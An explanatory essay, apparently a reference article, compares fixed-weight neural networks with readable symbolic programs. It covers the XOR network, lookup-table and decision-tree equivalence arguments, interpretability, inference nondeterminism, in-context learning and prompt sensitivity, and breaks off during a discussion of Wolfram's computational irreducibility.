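# How predictable and controllable fixed-weight neural networks are, compared with readable symbolic programs

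## What is being compared?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers used in those steps, by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are good enough. A symbolic program, such as payroll software, is a set of explicit instructions or rules over named variables, written in a language people can read.

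A fixed-weight neural network is one whose weights no longer change while it is in use. Like a readable symbolic program, it turns an input into an output by fixed steps. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, lecture notes on proving things about networks, Bollig (2026) grants that networks are not programs in the usual sense, since a machine produces them, but points out that they too follow "a precise sequence of instructions". People can often work out what a readable program will do, find out why it did something, prove that it will never do a particular thing, and repair it when it goes wrong. It is much less obvious whether they can do the same with a fixed-weight network.

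### The forward pass

The smallest part of a network is a unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and another number called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total, z. The output is the unit's activation. A very common activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A set of Stanford lecture slides, *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, works through a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.87, and ReLU would leave it at 0.87. With a bias of -0.5, the total would be -0.13 and the activation 0.

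A layer is a row of units that all take the same inputs. In Bollig's definition it consists of a table of weights A, a list of biases b and an activation function g, and it turns the input x into g(Ax + b). A network is a sequence of layers in which each one's output is the next one's input. If w stands for all the weights and biases together, the whole thing is

y = f(x; w)

and one evaluation of it, from input to output, is a forward pass. Training changes w. Afterwards w is a constant, and y depends on x alone. The transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, also has attention layers, which combine information from different places in a text, but its forward pass is still a function of x and w.

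### From one pass to a whole text

A language model takes a text, called its context, and outputs a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and -0.5 for "that". A function called softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum, turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A few lines of ordinary code then choose one token, add it to the end of the context, and run the forward pass again on the longer text. This repeats until the code chooses a special token that marks the end. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes, all with the same weights w.

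If the code that chooses the next token always takes the most probable one, the same context produces exactly the same text every time. More often the code draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The draw happens after the forward pass has finished, and f itself contains no randomness.

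A language model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. A user can put a few worked examples of a new task into the context, and the model will often then do that task, although only the context and the activations have changed. Companies also use the context to set a model's general behaviour. The system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which the software puts before whatever the user types, is 1,700 words long, according to Jurafsky and Martin. The examples and the system prompt are both part of the input x. The function stays the same, but x can be very long and can contain instructions, and in that respect a language model is less like a pocket calculator than the formula suggests.

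### One function in two forms

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. As a program it is one line:

```
return a != b
```

As a network it needs two units in the middle and one at the end:

```
s  = a + b
h1 = ReLU(s)
h2 = ReLU(s - 1)
y  = h1 - 2*h2
```

(The variable s is only shorthand. Each middle unit adds the two inputs with weights of 1.) Exclusive-or has long been used in teaching because it shows what ReLU is for, and Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville open their textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* with it. Without ReLU, any stack of layers reduces to an expression of the form p·a + q·b + r. The first three cases in the table below come out right only if r = 0, q = 1 and p = 1, and the last case then comes out as 2 instead of 0.

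| a | b | s | h1 | h2 | Network: y | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | false |

If true counts as 1 and false as 0, the columns agree. But calling both systems correct requires a specification, which states precisely what outputs are allowed for which inputs. Bollig assigns writing the specification for this example as an exercise. Both systems meet this specification, which requires the output to be the exclusive-or of the two inputs for every pair drawn from 0 and 1.

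For the input (0.5, 0.5), the sum s is 1, so h1 is 1, h2 is 0, and the network returns 1. Nobody chose this output, because the specification covers only four other points. Given the same input, the program returns false because the two numbers are equal.

The network alone isn't at fault here, since nobody decided what the program should do with halves either. But anyone who reads the program's one line can see that it returns false for any two equal numbers and true for any two unequal ones. The network's general rule takes some working out. Its output is 0 when s is 0 or less, rises to 1 as s goes from 0 to 1, and then falls by 1 for every further increase of 1 in s, so (3, 5) gives -6. A person can work this out by hand for a network this small. Larger networks are mostly used on inputs for which, as with (0.5, 0.5), nobody specified an output. Training compares their outputs with right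 answers on a finite list of examples, and the resulting weights determine the output for every other input.

Two systems are input-output equivalent when they give the same output for every input, even if they compute it differently. The program and the network in the example are equivalent on the four pairs of bits but not on all pairs of real numbers. Equivalent networks can have different weights. Replacing h1 with ReLU(10*s) and the last line with y = 0.1*h1 - 2*h2 changes the network's weights but none of its outputs. Bollig treats equivalence over a chosen set of inputs as a property worth proving, because it would let an engineer replace a large network with a smaller one. For classifiers, his definition requires only that both networks pick the same category, not that they output the same numbers.

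Exclusive-or is unusual in having a complete specification. As Bollig observes, nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog, and if somebody could, the network would probably be unnecessary. For such tasks, people can write only partial specifications, such as that small changes to an image should not change its category, or that a loan decision should be the same for two applicants who differ only in gender. The small network here meets one partial specification on all real inputs, which is that swapping a and b never changes the output, since the output depends only on their sum. Proving that a network meets a partial specification can be valuable, but the network may still classify a dog as a cat.

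### Predicting, inspecting, controlling

"Understanding" a system can mean several things, and arguments about networks and programs often slide from one to another.

Predicting a system means saying what it will do before it runs. This is easy for a single known input with either kind of system, because one can run a copy. It is harder for inputs that nobody has tried, or for whole ranges of inputs, as when asking whether the output will ever go above 1. For the exclusive-or network, a person can work out from the weights, without running anything, that it never will.

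Inspecting means finding out why an output arose. In the exclusive-or network, when the inputs are bits, h1 is the number of ones and h2 is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The last line subtracts 2 from the count when both inputs are 1. This explains the output, and we can use it to identify which part would be at fault if (1, 1) came out wrong.

Control means making a deliberate change and getting the intended effect without unwanted ones. To turn exclusive-or into plain "or", a programmer replaces `a != b` with `a or b`; in the network, changing the -2 to -1 has the same effect on all four pairs. Anyone who has a network's file can overwrite any weight in it, just as anyone can type over a line of code. The harder part of control is knowing which weight to change and what else depends on it.

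A person can have one of these abilities and lack another. Someone who has memorised the four rows of the table can predict the network's output on bits without being able to explain it. An engineer can retrain a network on new examples and change its behaviour roughly as intended without knowing which weights did what. Anyone who claims that networks are "as transparent as code", or hopelessly opaque, should therefore say which ability they mean and over which inputs.

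### Numbers without names

The remark that h1 counts the ones is a comment in the programmer's sense, added by a person. The network consists only of the numbers. The comment was easy to write here because a person also chose the numbers, each for a purpose. Normally training sets the numbers, and it produces no comments explaining them.

As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the training procedure for a language model runs the network on real text and, at each position, looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is near 0 if the probability was high and large if it was low. The procedure then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats. In this basic form, the loss depends only on the outputs, so an arrangement of weights that a person could follow gets the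 same loss as a tangled one with the same outputs. No one names any part of the network during the process. According to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, the designer needs to find only "the right general function family", and training then selects a function from that family.

Bollig illustrates the difference with two networks, each with two inputs, three units in the middle and one output. The first has weights of 1, -1 and 0, and a little algebra shows that it computes the larger of its inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and -1.03, and Bollig says it is "less clear" what it computes. In his examples, it outputs 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93).

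The output can be far from the larger input, although a reader will probably guess from the three results that it is the larger input again, with some noise. A comment saying so would be plausible but wrong. For (-5, -3), the larger input is -3, but all three middle units give 0, so the output is just the final bias, 0.07. For (100, 0), the larger input is 100 and the output is about 107.9.

Researchers who try to explain what a network's weights do often compare the job to reverse engineering. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to a compiled program, the string of machine instructions a computer runs, and the network's architecture to the machine that runs it. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, compares the field's work to recovering source code from a compiled file.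 The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the ambition as an account of a network's computation that might be as explicit as pseudocode.

Comparing a trained network to a compiled program works well up to a point. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah recounts how people make ordinary software: they start with planning documents, write source code from them, and then compile it. The compiler removes the names and comments that people wrote in the source code, but a trained network never had any, so there may be no tidy original to recover.

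The code that trains and runs a neural network can be readable, and it is easy to mistake for the network being compared here. The programmer Simon Willison describes minGPT, a small implementation of OpenAI's GPT model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, as a few hundred lines of code with extensive comments (Willison (2022), in *karpathy/minGPT*). Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt*, fit the whole algorithm, including training, into 200 lines of plain Python. A patient reader can understand every line. But these lines specify only how to evaluate f and adjust w, and they would be the same for a model that writes good medical advice and one that writes bad advice, because those models differ in w.

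The exclusive-or network has nine weights and biases, counting the two biases that are 0. Karpathy's microgpt, which learns to invent people's names, has 4,192, according to the course page *Karpathy's MicroGPT*. In 2026 Willison was running Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion, on his laptop. Qwen 3.8 is three billion times the size of the exclusive-or network, and reading its weights aloud at one per second would take more than 850 years.

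## Does being a fixed function make a network equivalent to a program?

A fixed-weight network of any size is a function of its input, as many programs are. Some people conclude that the two are equivalent, and that whatever people can do with a program they can also do with a network. They argue from determinism, from lookup tables, or from the fact that networks and programs can simulate each other. If these arguments worked, people would not need to read a network's weights, which are hard to read in a modern network because of its size.

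### Determinism

1. Once its weights are fixed, a network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.
2. People can predict any system that always gives the same output for the same input.
3. Therefore people can predict a fixed-weight network, just as they can predict a program.

Premise 1 is close to true. In a language model, the random draw happens outside the forward pass, and an engineer can switch it off. Rounding can still cause small differences when two machines add the same numbers in a different order. Premise 2 is weak. The input to a deterministic system determines its output, but that doesn't mean anyone can tell what the output is without doing the computation.

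Some very short symbolic programs are already hard to predict, although nothing in them is hidden:

```
steps = 0
while n != 1:
    n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3*n + 1
    steps = steps + 1
```

The loop halves n if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 26 it stops after 10 steps, and starting from 28 it stops after 18. Starting from 27 it takes 111 steps, and n climbs as high as 9,232. The Collatz conjecture is the claim that the loop stops for every positive whole number, and mathematicians spent decades trying to prove it without success.

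Determinism is still useful. An engineer can record an input that caused a failure, replay it on a copy of the network, change one word or one weight, and compare the results. But replaying works only for inputs the engineer already has. Determinism alone doesn't let people predict the outputs for untried inputs by reading. The Collatz program is deterministic too, but people can't predict its outputs by reading it, as they can with `a != b`.

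### The lookup table

1. A language model can receive only finitely many different inputs, because its vocabulary and its context length are limited.
2. In principle, somebody could write down the output for each input in a table.
3. Anyone could look up any row of this table, and its outputs would be exactly the network's.
4. Therefore the network is in effect a lookup table, and there is nothing further in it to understand.

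The premises are true, at least if "in principle" allows for a table far too large to build. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of at most 1,024 tokens. A table with one row for each full-length input would need 50,257^1,024 rows, or about 10^4,814. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights, which fit on an ordinary laptop.

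Ordinary programs can also be written as finite tables of inputs and outputs. If a and b are 64-bit integers, the table for `a != b` has 2^128 rows, or about 3.4 × 10^38. People still treat the program as a line of code and understand it by reading that line rather than the table.

Regardless of size, the step from the premises to the conclusion is also flawed because it infers what a system is like inside from its outputs alone. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that shows why this inference fails in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types to it.

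Block imagines every conversation that two parties could type in an hour. A large team of programmers records on tape all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When a person types a sentence A, a machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue this way for the full hour. Block judges that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

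Philosophers have disputed that verdict, but the argument here needs only a weaker point. A machine that searches a tape and a person who thinks up answers could give the same replies, so an observer couldn't tell from the replies alone which one produced them. Similarly, a network could match every row of a table and still compute its outputs in a completely different way.

Block considered the objection that his machine is impossibly large. He calculated that it would have to cover 10^1,500 hour-long conversations, using an estimate of 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences and supposing that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. His main reply was that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence. That reply is fair for his purpose, but it can't support the claim that a network is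 as predictable or controllable as a table, because people can't consult or edit a table that nobody can build.

Even if they could, the table would make some changes easy and others hard. A programmer could change one reply in Block's machine by editing one recorded conversation and leaving the others alone. But to change the town where Aunt Bertha grew up, the programmers would have to find and edit every conversation that the town affects. In a program that stores her home town as a named variable, they would only have to change one line.

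### Simulation in both directions

1. A program can reproduce the outputs of any fixed-weight network, and a network can reproduce the outputs of any program whose inputs and running time are limited.
2. If two systems can each reproduce the other's outputs exactly, neither is more opaque than the other.
3. Therefore networks are no more opaque than programs.

Premise 1 has good support. A programmer can turn a network into a program by writing out all of its multiplications and additions. Conversely, a network can reproduce any Boolean circuit (a fixed arrangement of "and", "or" and "not" gates) without vastly more units than the circuit has gates. *Programming by Rewards* (2020) proves an exact equivalence for one narrow class of systems: decision trees, programs in a small language called Imp, and three-layer networks with certain restrictions on their weights and activations can all express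 the same functions.

Writing out the arithmetic doesn't help a reader much, though. A model with 27 billion weights would become a program with 27 billion unnamed constants. To understand the network, a reader needs a translation into something easier to read than the weights. Decision trees look promising because they reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, which people can follow one at a time. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to convert a network into an exactly equivalent tree, and presents the result as a step towards opening the black box.

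The method depends on the fact that a ReLU unit is either on (it passes on its total) or off (it gives 0). Once we know which units are on, everything left in the network is multiplication by constants and addition. In the exclusive-or network, h1 is on when a + b is above 0, and h2 is on when a + b is above 1. With both off, the output is 0. With only h1 on, it is a + b. With both on, it is (a + b) - 2(a + b - 1), which simplifies to 2 - (a + b). The whole network is therefore the same function as this program:

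```
if a + b <= 0:
    return 0
elif a + b <= 1:
    return a + b
else:
    return 2 - (a + b)
```

The network and the program give the same output for all real-number inputs, not only for bits. In this case the program is easier to understand than the weights, as supporters of the translation hope.

In a network with more layers, the tree first tests the units of the first layer. Each branch then fixes which of those units are on, so the total of a second-layer unit is again a weighted sum of the original inputs. The weights in this sum come from multiplying the two layers' weights together, leaving out the units that are off. The next test therefore has the same form as the earlier ones, but with different numbers on each branch. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that, for fully connected ReLU networks with one output unit,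 this tree matches the network on every input.

The difficulty is the number of branches. Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so n units have up to 2^n activation patterns, and the tree has up to 2^n leaves (the end points that give its answers). Aytekin notes that just 64 units in the first layer lead to 2^64 branches, about 18 billion billion, which he calls "intractable".

Some patterns may never occur. In the exclusive-or network, h2 can't be on while h1 is off, so only three of the four patterns occur. How many occur depends heavily on the number of inputs. With two inputs, the 64 units in a layer correspond to 64 lines, which divide a plane into at most 2,081 regions, one for each pattern. But with 64 or more inputs that can take any value, and weights that aren't redundant, all 2^64 patterns occur, because the inputs can be chosen to give the units any combination of totals. Even a small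 photograph has thousands of inputs, so removing the impossible branches from an image network's tree may not shrink it by much.

Aytekin's own example is small. He trained a network with four hidden units to compute x², using 5,000 values of x between -2.5 and 2.5. (The units use a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative totals by 0.3 instead of replacing them with 0, but the method is the same.) The full tree has 16 leaves, and many of its tests are pointless, such as asking whether x is below 0.32 after establishing that it is below -1.16. Removing these leaves 5. Written as a program, the pruned tree is:

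```
if x < -1.16:  return -3.67*x - 3.22
if x < 0.11:   return -1.00*x - 0.12
if x < 0.32:   return  2.37*x - 0.50
if x <= 1:     return  0.55*x + 0.09
return 3.47*x - 2.83
```

These five lines reveal errors that are hard to see in the network's 13 weights and biases. The output at 0.11 is about -0.24, although no real number has a negative square. At 10 it is about 31.9 instead of 100. As Aytekin notes, the boundaries aren't symmetrical around 0, so the network didn't learn that x and -x have the same square.

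It is much less clear that the method helps with the networks people worry about. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) takes a more modest approach, mapping each decision the network has computed to one path through a tree. A path is manageable because it contains at most one test per unit, but a tree made from such paths covers only the decisions used to build it.

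Aytekin's claim extends to smooth activation functions, which bend gradually and have no sharp corner at 0, but his tree then needs infinitely many branches for a single unit, and he concedes that this may not be useful. GPT-2 uses a smooth activation function. Its attention layers also multiply together quantities that both depend on the input, which produces curved functions whatever the activation. GPT-2 therefore has no finite, exact tree of this kind.

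### What equal outputs leave open

Premise 2 of the simulation argument is false even when an exact translation exists. Two systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs share anything that depends only on outputs, such as how often they are right, but they need not share most of what makes a program easy to work with.

A network can be much smaller than an equivalent decision tree. Jaakkola and Lee proved in *Locally Constant Networks* that networks built from the slopes of ReLU networks are equivalent to decision trees, and that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves. Thirty units could therefore represent a tree with over a billion leaves, because the network uses the same weights on many branches. Two networks that approximate the same function can also differ greatly in size. *On the Relative Expressiveness of Bayesian and Neural Networks* (2018) mentions that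 a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function but may need exponentially many units, while a deeper network may need far fewer.

**The cost of answering a question.** The expressions 3,599 and 59 × 61 stand for the same number, but only the second makes it obvious that the number isn't prime. Similarly, the three-branch program above makes it easy to check that the exclusive-or network never outputs more than 1. Someone with GPT-2's full table who wanted to know whether any context makes a particular word the most probable one might have to go through all 10^4,814 rows. The cost for a single input can move in the opposite direction from the size. For a second small network, which sorts points into two crescent shapes, Aytekin's tree stores 39 numbers to the network's 15, but it needs on average only about 8 multiplications and additions per input, where the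 network needs 25. (For programs in general, no method can answer every question of this kind, whatever form they are in.)

Two systems can agree on every input and still differ in what edits they allow. In the three-branch program, a programmer can replace the middle answer, a + b, with 0, which changes the output only when a + b is above 0 and no more than 1. No choice of weights makes exactly the same change to the exclusive-or network. The edited program's output jumps from 0 to almost 1 as a + b passes 1, whereas a ReLU network's output always varies continuously with its input.

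A reader can check a tax program against the tax rules clause by clause if the programmer wrote it to follow them. Aytekin's network is supposed to output x times x, but the boundaries in his tree, at -1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1, correspond to nothing in that specification. They are the points where the units happen to switch. A reader can follow every line of the five-line program without finding any reason for these numbers, and the program `return x*x` would be both shorter and correct.

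### Every weight is open to view

It is possible to examine what happens inside a network, although some people conclude otherwise because nobody wrote its rules and its weights have no labels. Anyone who has the file can read every weight, calculate every unit's activation for any input, change one of those activations, and rerun the rest of the network to see the effect. Neuroscientists cannot do all this with a living brain.

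The word "closed" also covers two different obstacles. The first is that a company may keep its model's weights secret, but companies also keep the source code of ordinary software secret, and publishing the file removes this obstacle in either case. The second is that people may still not understand what the published weights do. This depends on current knowledge, and it can be true of one network and false of another. For example, the weights of Aytekin's fixed-weight network for x² are enough to give a complete and fairly short account of what it does.

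### Curve-fitting or a search for programs

Zack M. Davis, a programmer who writes about AI risk, argued in 2024 that people would think more clearly about neural networks if they described them as function approximators. He describes training as curve-fitting and says the surprise of the past decade is that the fitted function often does well on new inputs too. He thinks words such as "training" encourage people to imagine a wild animal that might turn on its owner.

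One of Davis's examples is a system from 2013 that learned to play Atari video games. It adapted an older method that uses a table, with a row for each state of the game and a column for each possible action, to store estimates of how good each action is in each state. Such a table is useless when the positions of a ball and paddle vary continuously, because the exact same state almost never comes up twice. The researchers replaced the table with a network, which could give sensible estimates for states similar to those it had already processed. Davis reasonably finds this description more informative than saying that an artificial brain learned to play games. The example also shows how much the lookup-table argument leaves out, since the researchers used a network for its ability to handle states that had no entry in the table.

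Davis accepts that nobody understands function approximators the way programmers understand source code, and that this could be dangerous. Several commenters objected that little follows from his vocabulary. One compared it to calling a program "just" a list of bits, which is true of every program and so gives no information about what any particular one can do. Another pointed out that "function approximator" leaves out how the function is computed, and suggested that a network good at chess might well compute its moves by looking ahead.

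In January 2026, Zach Furman hypothesized that deep learning works because training in effect searches for simple programs that explain the data. He calls this program synthesis, and he uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces that each depend on only a few inputs. He claims that training arranges the weights to carry out a learned procedure in addition to the steps that every network's forward pass has. He compares this to an engineer configuring a general-purpose chip to act as a particular circuit.

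His clearest example is a small network trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network saw only some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers in training. At first it got those right and did no better than chance on the others. Much later in training it began to get the others right too, and researchers who examined its weights found that it represented numbers as angles and added them. Furman points out that a network that had memorised the answers to all 12,769 pairs would compute the same function on them, but we would still want to say that it worked differently. Block made essentially the same point with his tape.

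In the comments, a reader with a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory wrote that he found little in the essay beyond the idea that programs are fancy curves. Furman replied that this was a different and nearly trivial claim, since programs are functions and a search for programs is therefore a search for functions. He found it surprising that a procedure that looks like generic curve-fitting should behave like a search that favours short programs, when nobody designed it to and nobody knows how to do such a search efficiently by other means.

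Some of the disagreement was about words, since "program synthesis" has been the name of an established field for about 60 years and mostly refers to other techniques. After rereading the essay with this in mind, the commenter was surprised that anyone still doubted its main idea. He expected networks to resemble living things or programs produced by simulated evolution, which are modular in many ways but have a lot of strange connections between their parts. Furman answered that most practitioners still assume a network is a black-box approximator whose weights have no particular meaning.

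Davis's and Furman's views of what a network is are compatible, because a network that adds by means of angles is also a function fitted to examples. To guess how a network will behave on a new input, Davis would look first at the training data and how the fitted function fills the gaps between examples, while Furman would look for the procedure that the weights carry out. Furman's approach does better in the addition example, because the memorising network and the angle-adding network got the same training pairs right and differed on the rest. It isn't clear how far this example generalises, and Furman says that such clean results are very rare.

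He answers the objection that most networks look like a mess inside. Someone who studied the chip of an old games console by probing and disabling single transistors would also find a mess, with one transistor involved in keeping the score, drawing a figure and playing a sound, even though the chip is running a program. The analogy is a good reason not to conclude that a network contains no program, but it isn't evidence that there is one. It also gives little reason to expect that anyone could read such a program, since the console's engineers had the source code and people studying a network don't.

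Furman also admits that he can't yet say precisely what his hypothesis means. Changing one symbol in a program can turn it into a different program, but one can gradually change a network's weights until it goes from carrying out one procedure to carrying out another, and nothing marks where the first ends and the second begins. He thinks that a mathematical definition of the programs in a network would have to deal with this, and that nobody has such a definition yet.

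## How well can a network's behaviour be predicted before it runs?

Running a copy of a network on a known input predicts the network's output only if the two runs match. On a busy server, two runs of a language model on the same input often differ, even when the weights are the same and the code always picks the most probable token.

### Running the same prompt twice

Computers store the numbers in a network in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the result. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave an extreme example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then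 adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A language model's forward pass normally contains no step whose result depends on which of a graphics chip's cores finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got identical results every time. It found that unrepeatable outputs are mostly not caused by cores finishing their shares of a sum in an unpredictable order, which had been a common explanation.

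Identical requests can get slightly different scores because a server processes many users' requests together in batches. The software chooses the fastest way to divide up the sums for each batch size, so a request batched with 5 others may be calculated differently from the same request batched with 50. The content of the other requests doesn't matter, and no single user can know or control how many there are.

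A tiny difference in scores changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied, but this happens often enough in long replies to matter. Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and 8 with "New York City".

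The company rewrote the arithmetic routines to add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. The fix made the server slower. In a test with a smaller model and 1,000 short replies, the standard software took 26 seconds and the repeatable version took 55, or 42 after some improvements.

Other engineers have since tried to make repeatable output faster. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower routines, and the rate fell to 415. *LLM-42* instead generates tokens with the faster routines, recomputes recent ones in a fixed order, and goes back to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of requests never need to go back. *EigenAI* (2026) reports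 that repeatability adds about 1.8% to its own system's response time, whereas *CoRun* (2026) reports slowdowns of up to 36 times for a single matrix multiplication.

Repeatable arithmetic on one server also doesn't guarantee the same result on another. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that test accuracy varied across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, even when the model always took the most probable token. Storing the numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 reduced this variation a lot.

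A symbolic program that adds floating-point numbers in a varying order has the same problem, though payroll software can avoid it by counting whole cents. Engineers can make a network repeatable if they accept slower runs, but most providers have chosen speed.

### Fixed weights, changing behaviour

New inputs are harder to predict than repeated ones, partly because one part of an input can change what the network does with the rest. A one-line function shows how:

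```
def f(x1, y1, x2):
    return y1 / x1 * x2
```

Someone who tests this function only with x1 = 2 and y1 = 6 will find that it triples x2, so 5 becomes 15. If y1 is 10 instead, it multiplies x2 by 5, so 5 becomes 25. The first two inputs serve as a worked example whose ratio the function applies to x2, so changing the example changes the rule even though the code stays the same.

Language models do something similar, called in-context learning, with worked examples in the context. The idea that a network can learn without changing its weights is older than language models. In *Fixed-Weight Networks Can Learn* (1990), Cotter and Conwell proved that a recurrent network, which feeds its own activations back in as inputs, can approximate an ordinary learning algorithm by storing in its activations what the algorithm would have stored in the weights.

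So fixing the weights doesn't fix a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The rule for answering a user's question depends on everything else in the context.

A language model with fixed weights is like an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The Python interpreter's code is the same whether it is running payroll software or a game. To predict an employee's pay, a programmer would read the payroll program, not the interpreter, and rely on the Python manual for what each instruction does. A language model's context corresponds to the payroll program, but no manual describes what effect an English sentence will have on the network, so people have to find out by experiment.

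The token loop makes prediction harder still, because each token the code chooses becomes part of the next input. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through a small Llama model, first one at a time and then in batches, and generated 512 tokens for each. The two versions of a reply typically agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, they usually had almost nothing in common, word for word. Suppose that somebody could predict each next token with 99.9% accuracy, and that the errors were independent. They would still get a whole 500-token reply right only about 61% of the time. (Two replies can of course differ in their wording and say the same thing, and for many purposes it is enough to predict what a reply will say.)

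Many systems also let a language model use tools. Ordinary code carries out a web search or runs a program the model has written, then adds the result to the context. Predicting the tenth step of such a task would require predicting what the websites will return during the first nine. A symbolic program that reads web pages also depends on the outside world, but its programmer can limit a page's effect to one variable, such as a price. When a page goes into a language model's context, every sentence on it is part of the input to every later pass.

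### Small changes of wording

Under Python's rules, adding a comment to a program doesn't change what the program does, but no such rule covers prompts. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the questions in six multiple-choice tests in ways that should not affect the answers. They introduced typos and stray spaces, padded the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, added material such as a persona, and paraphrased the questions. A language model and three human annotators checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed to answer.

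The table gives some of the results. Each figure is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original questions to the worst variant of that kind, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

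Because the figures take the worst variant of each kind, chance alone would push many of them above 0. Romanou and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with as little reasoning as its settings allow, which probably made it do worse than it would in normal use. But when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning before answering, its average loss under the most damaging changes fell only from 2.79 points to 2.38. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Some older models were far more erratic. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites gaps of up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

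A model can respond consistently to the same prompt and still react unpredictably to rewording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a test in which language models had to choose 20 genes from the same experimental data. Two similarly worded prompts produced lists that ranged from nearly identical to barely overlapping, depending on the model. The lists could barely overlap even when each prompt on its own gave almost the same list every time. A scientist who checked such a model by running one prompt repeatedly would overestimate its reliability.

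### Short programs with no known shortcut

Not all of this difficulty comes from unreadable weights, since the readable Collatz loop is hard to predict too. Another example is Rule 30, a program with a single rule:

```
new = left ^ (centre | right)
```

The program works on a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step it replaces each cell with a value calculated from that cell and its two neighbours, where `|` means "or" and `^` means exclusive-or. If the row starts with a single 1 in the middle, the middle cell's first ten values are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. No known formula gives its value at step one million with much less work than running the program that far.

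The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a computation irreducible if no method gets its result substantially faster than carrying it out. No one has found such a shortcut for Rule 30, but that doesn't prove none exists, so Rule 30 is only suspected of being irreducible. Some of its behaviour is still easy to predict. The leftmost 1 moves one place to the left at every step, because a 0 with a 0 on its left and a 1 on its right always becomes 1. Anyone who reads the rule can therefore work out where the leftmost 1 will be at step one million without running it.

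Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* that computational irreducibility also applies to trained networks. He studied simpler systems in which each cell of a grid follows one of two rules. To "train" a grid, he changed the rule of one random cell at a time and kept any change that didn't make the result worse, until the pattern on the grid died out after exactly 50 steps. This worked, but most of the resulting grids had no recognisable mechanism. A person could have built a simple solution by putting the second rule in one well-chosen place, but the random search usually missed it.

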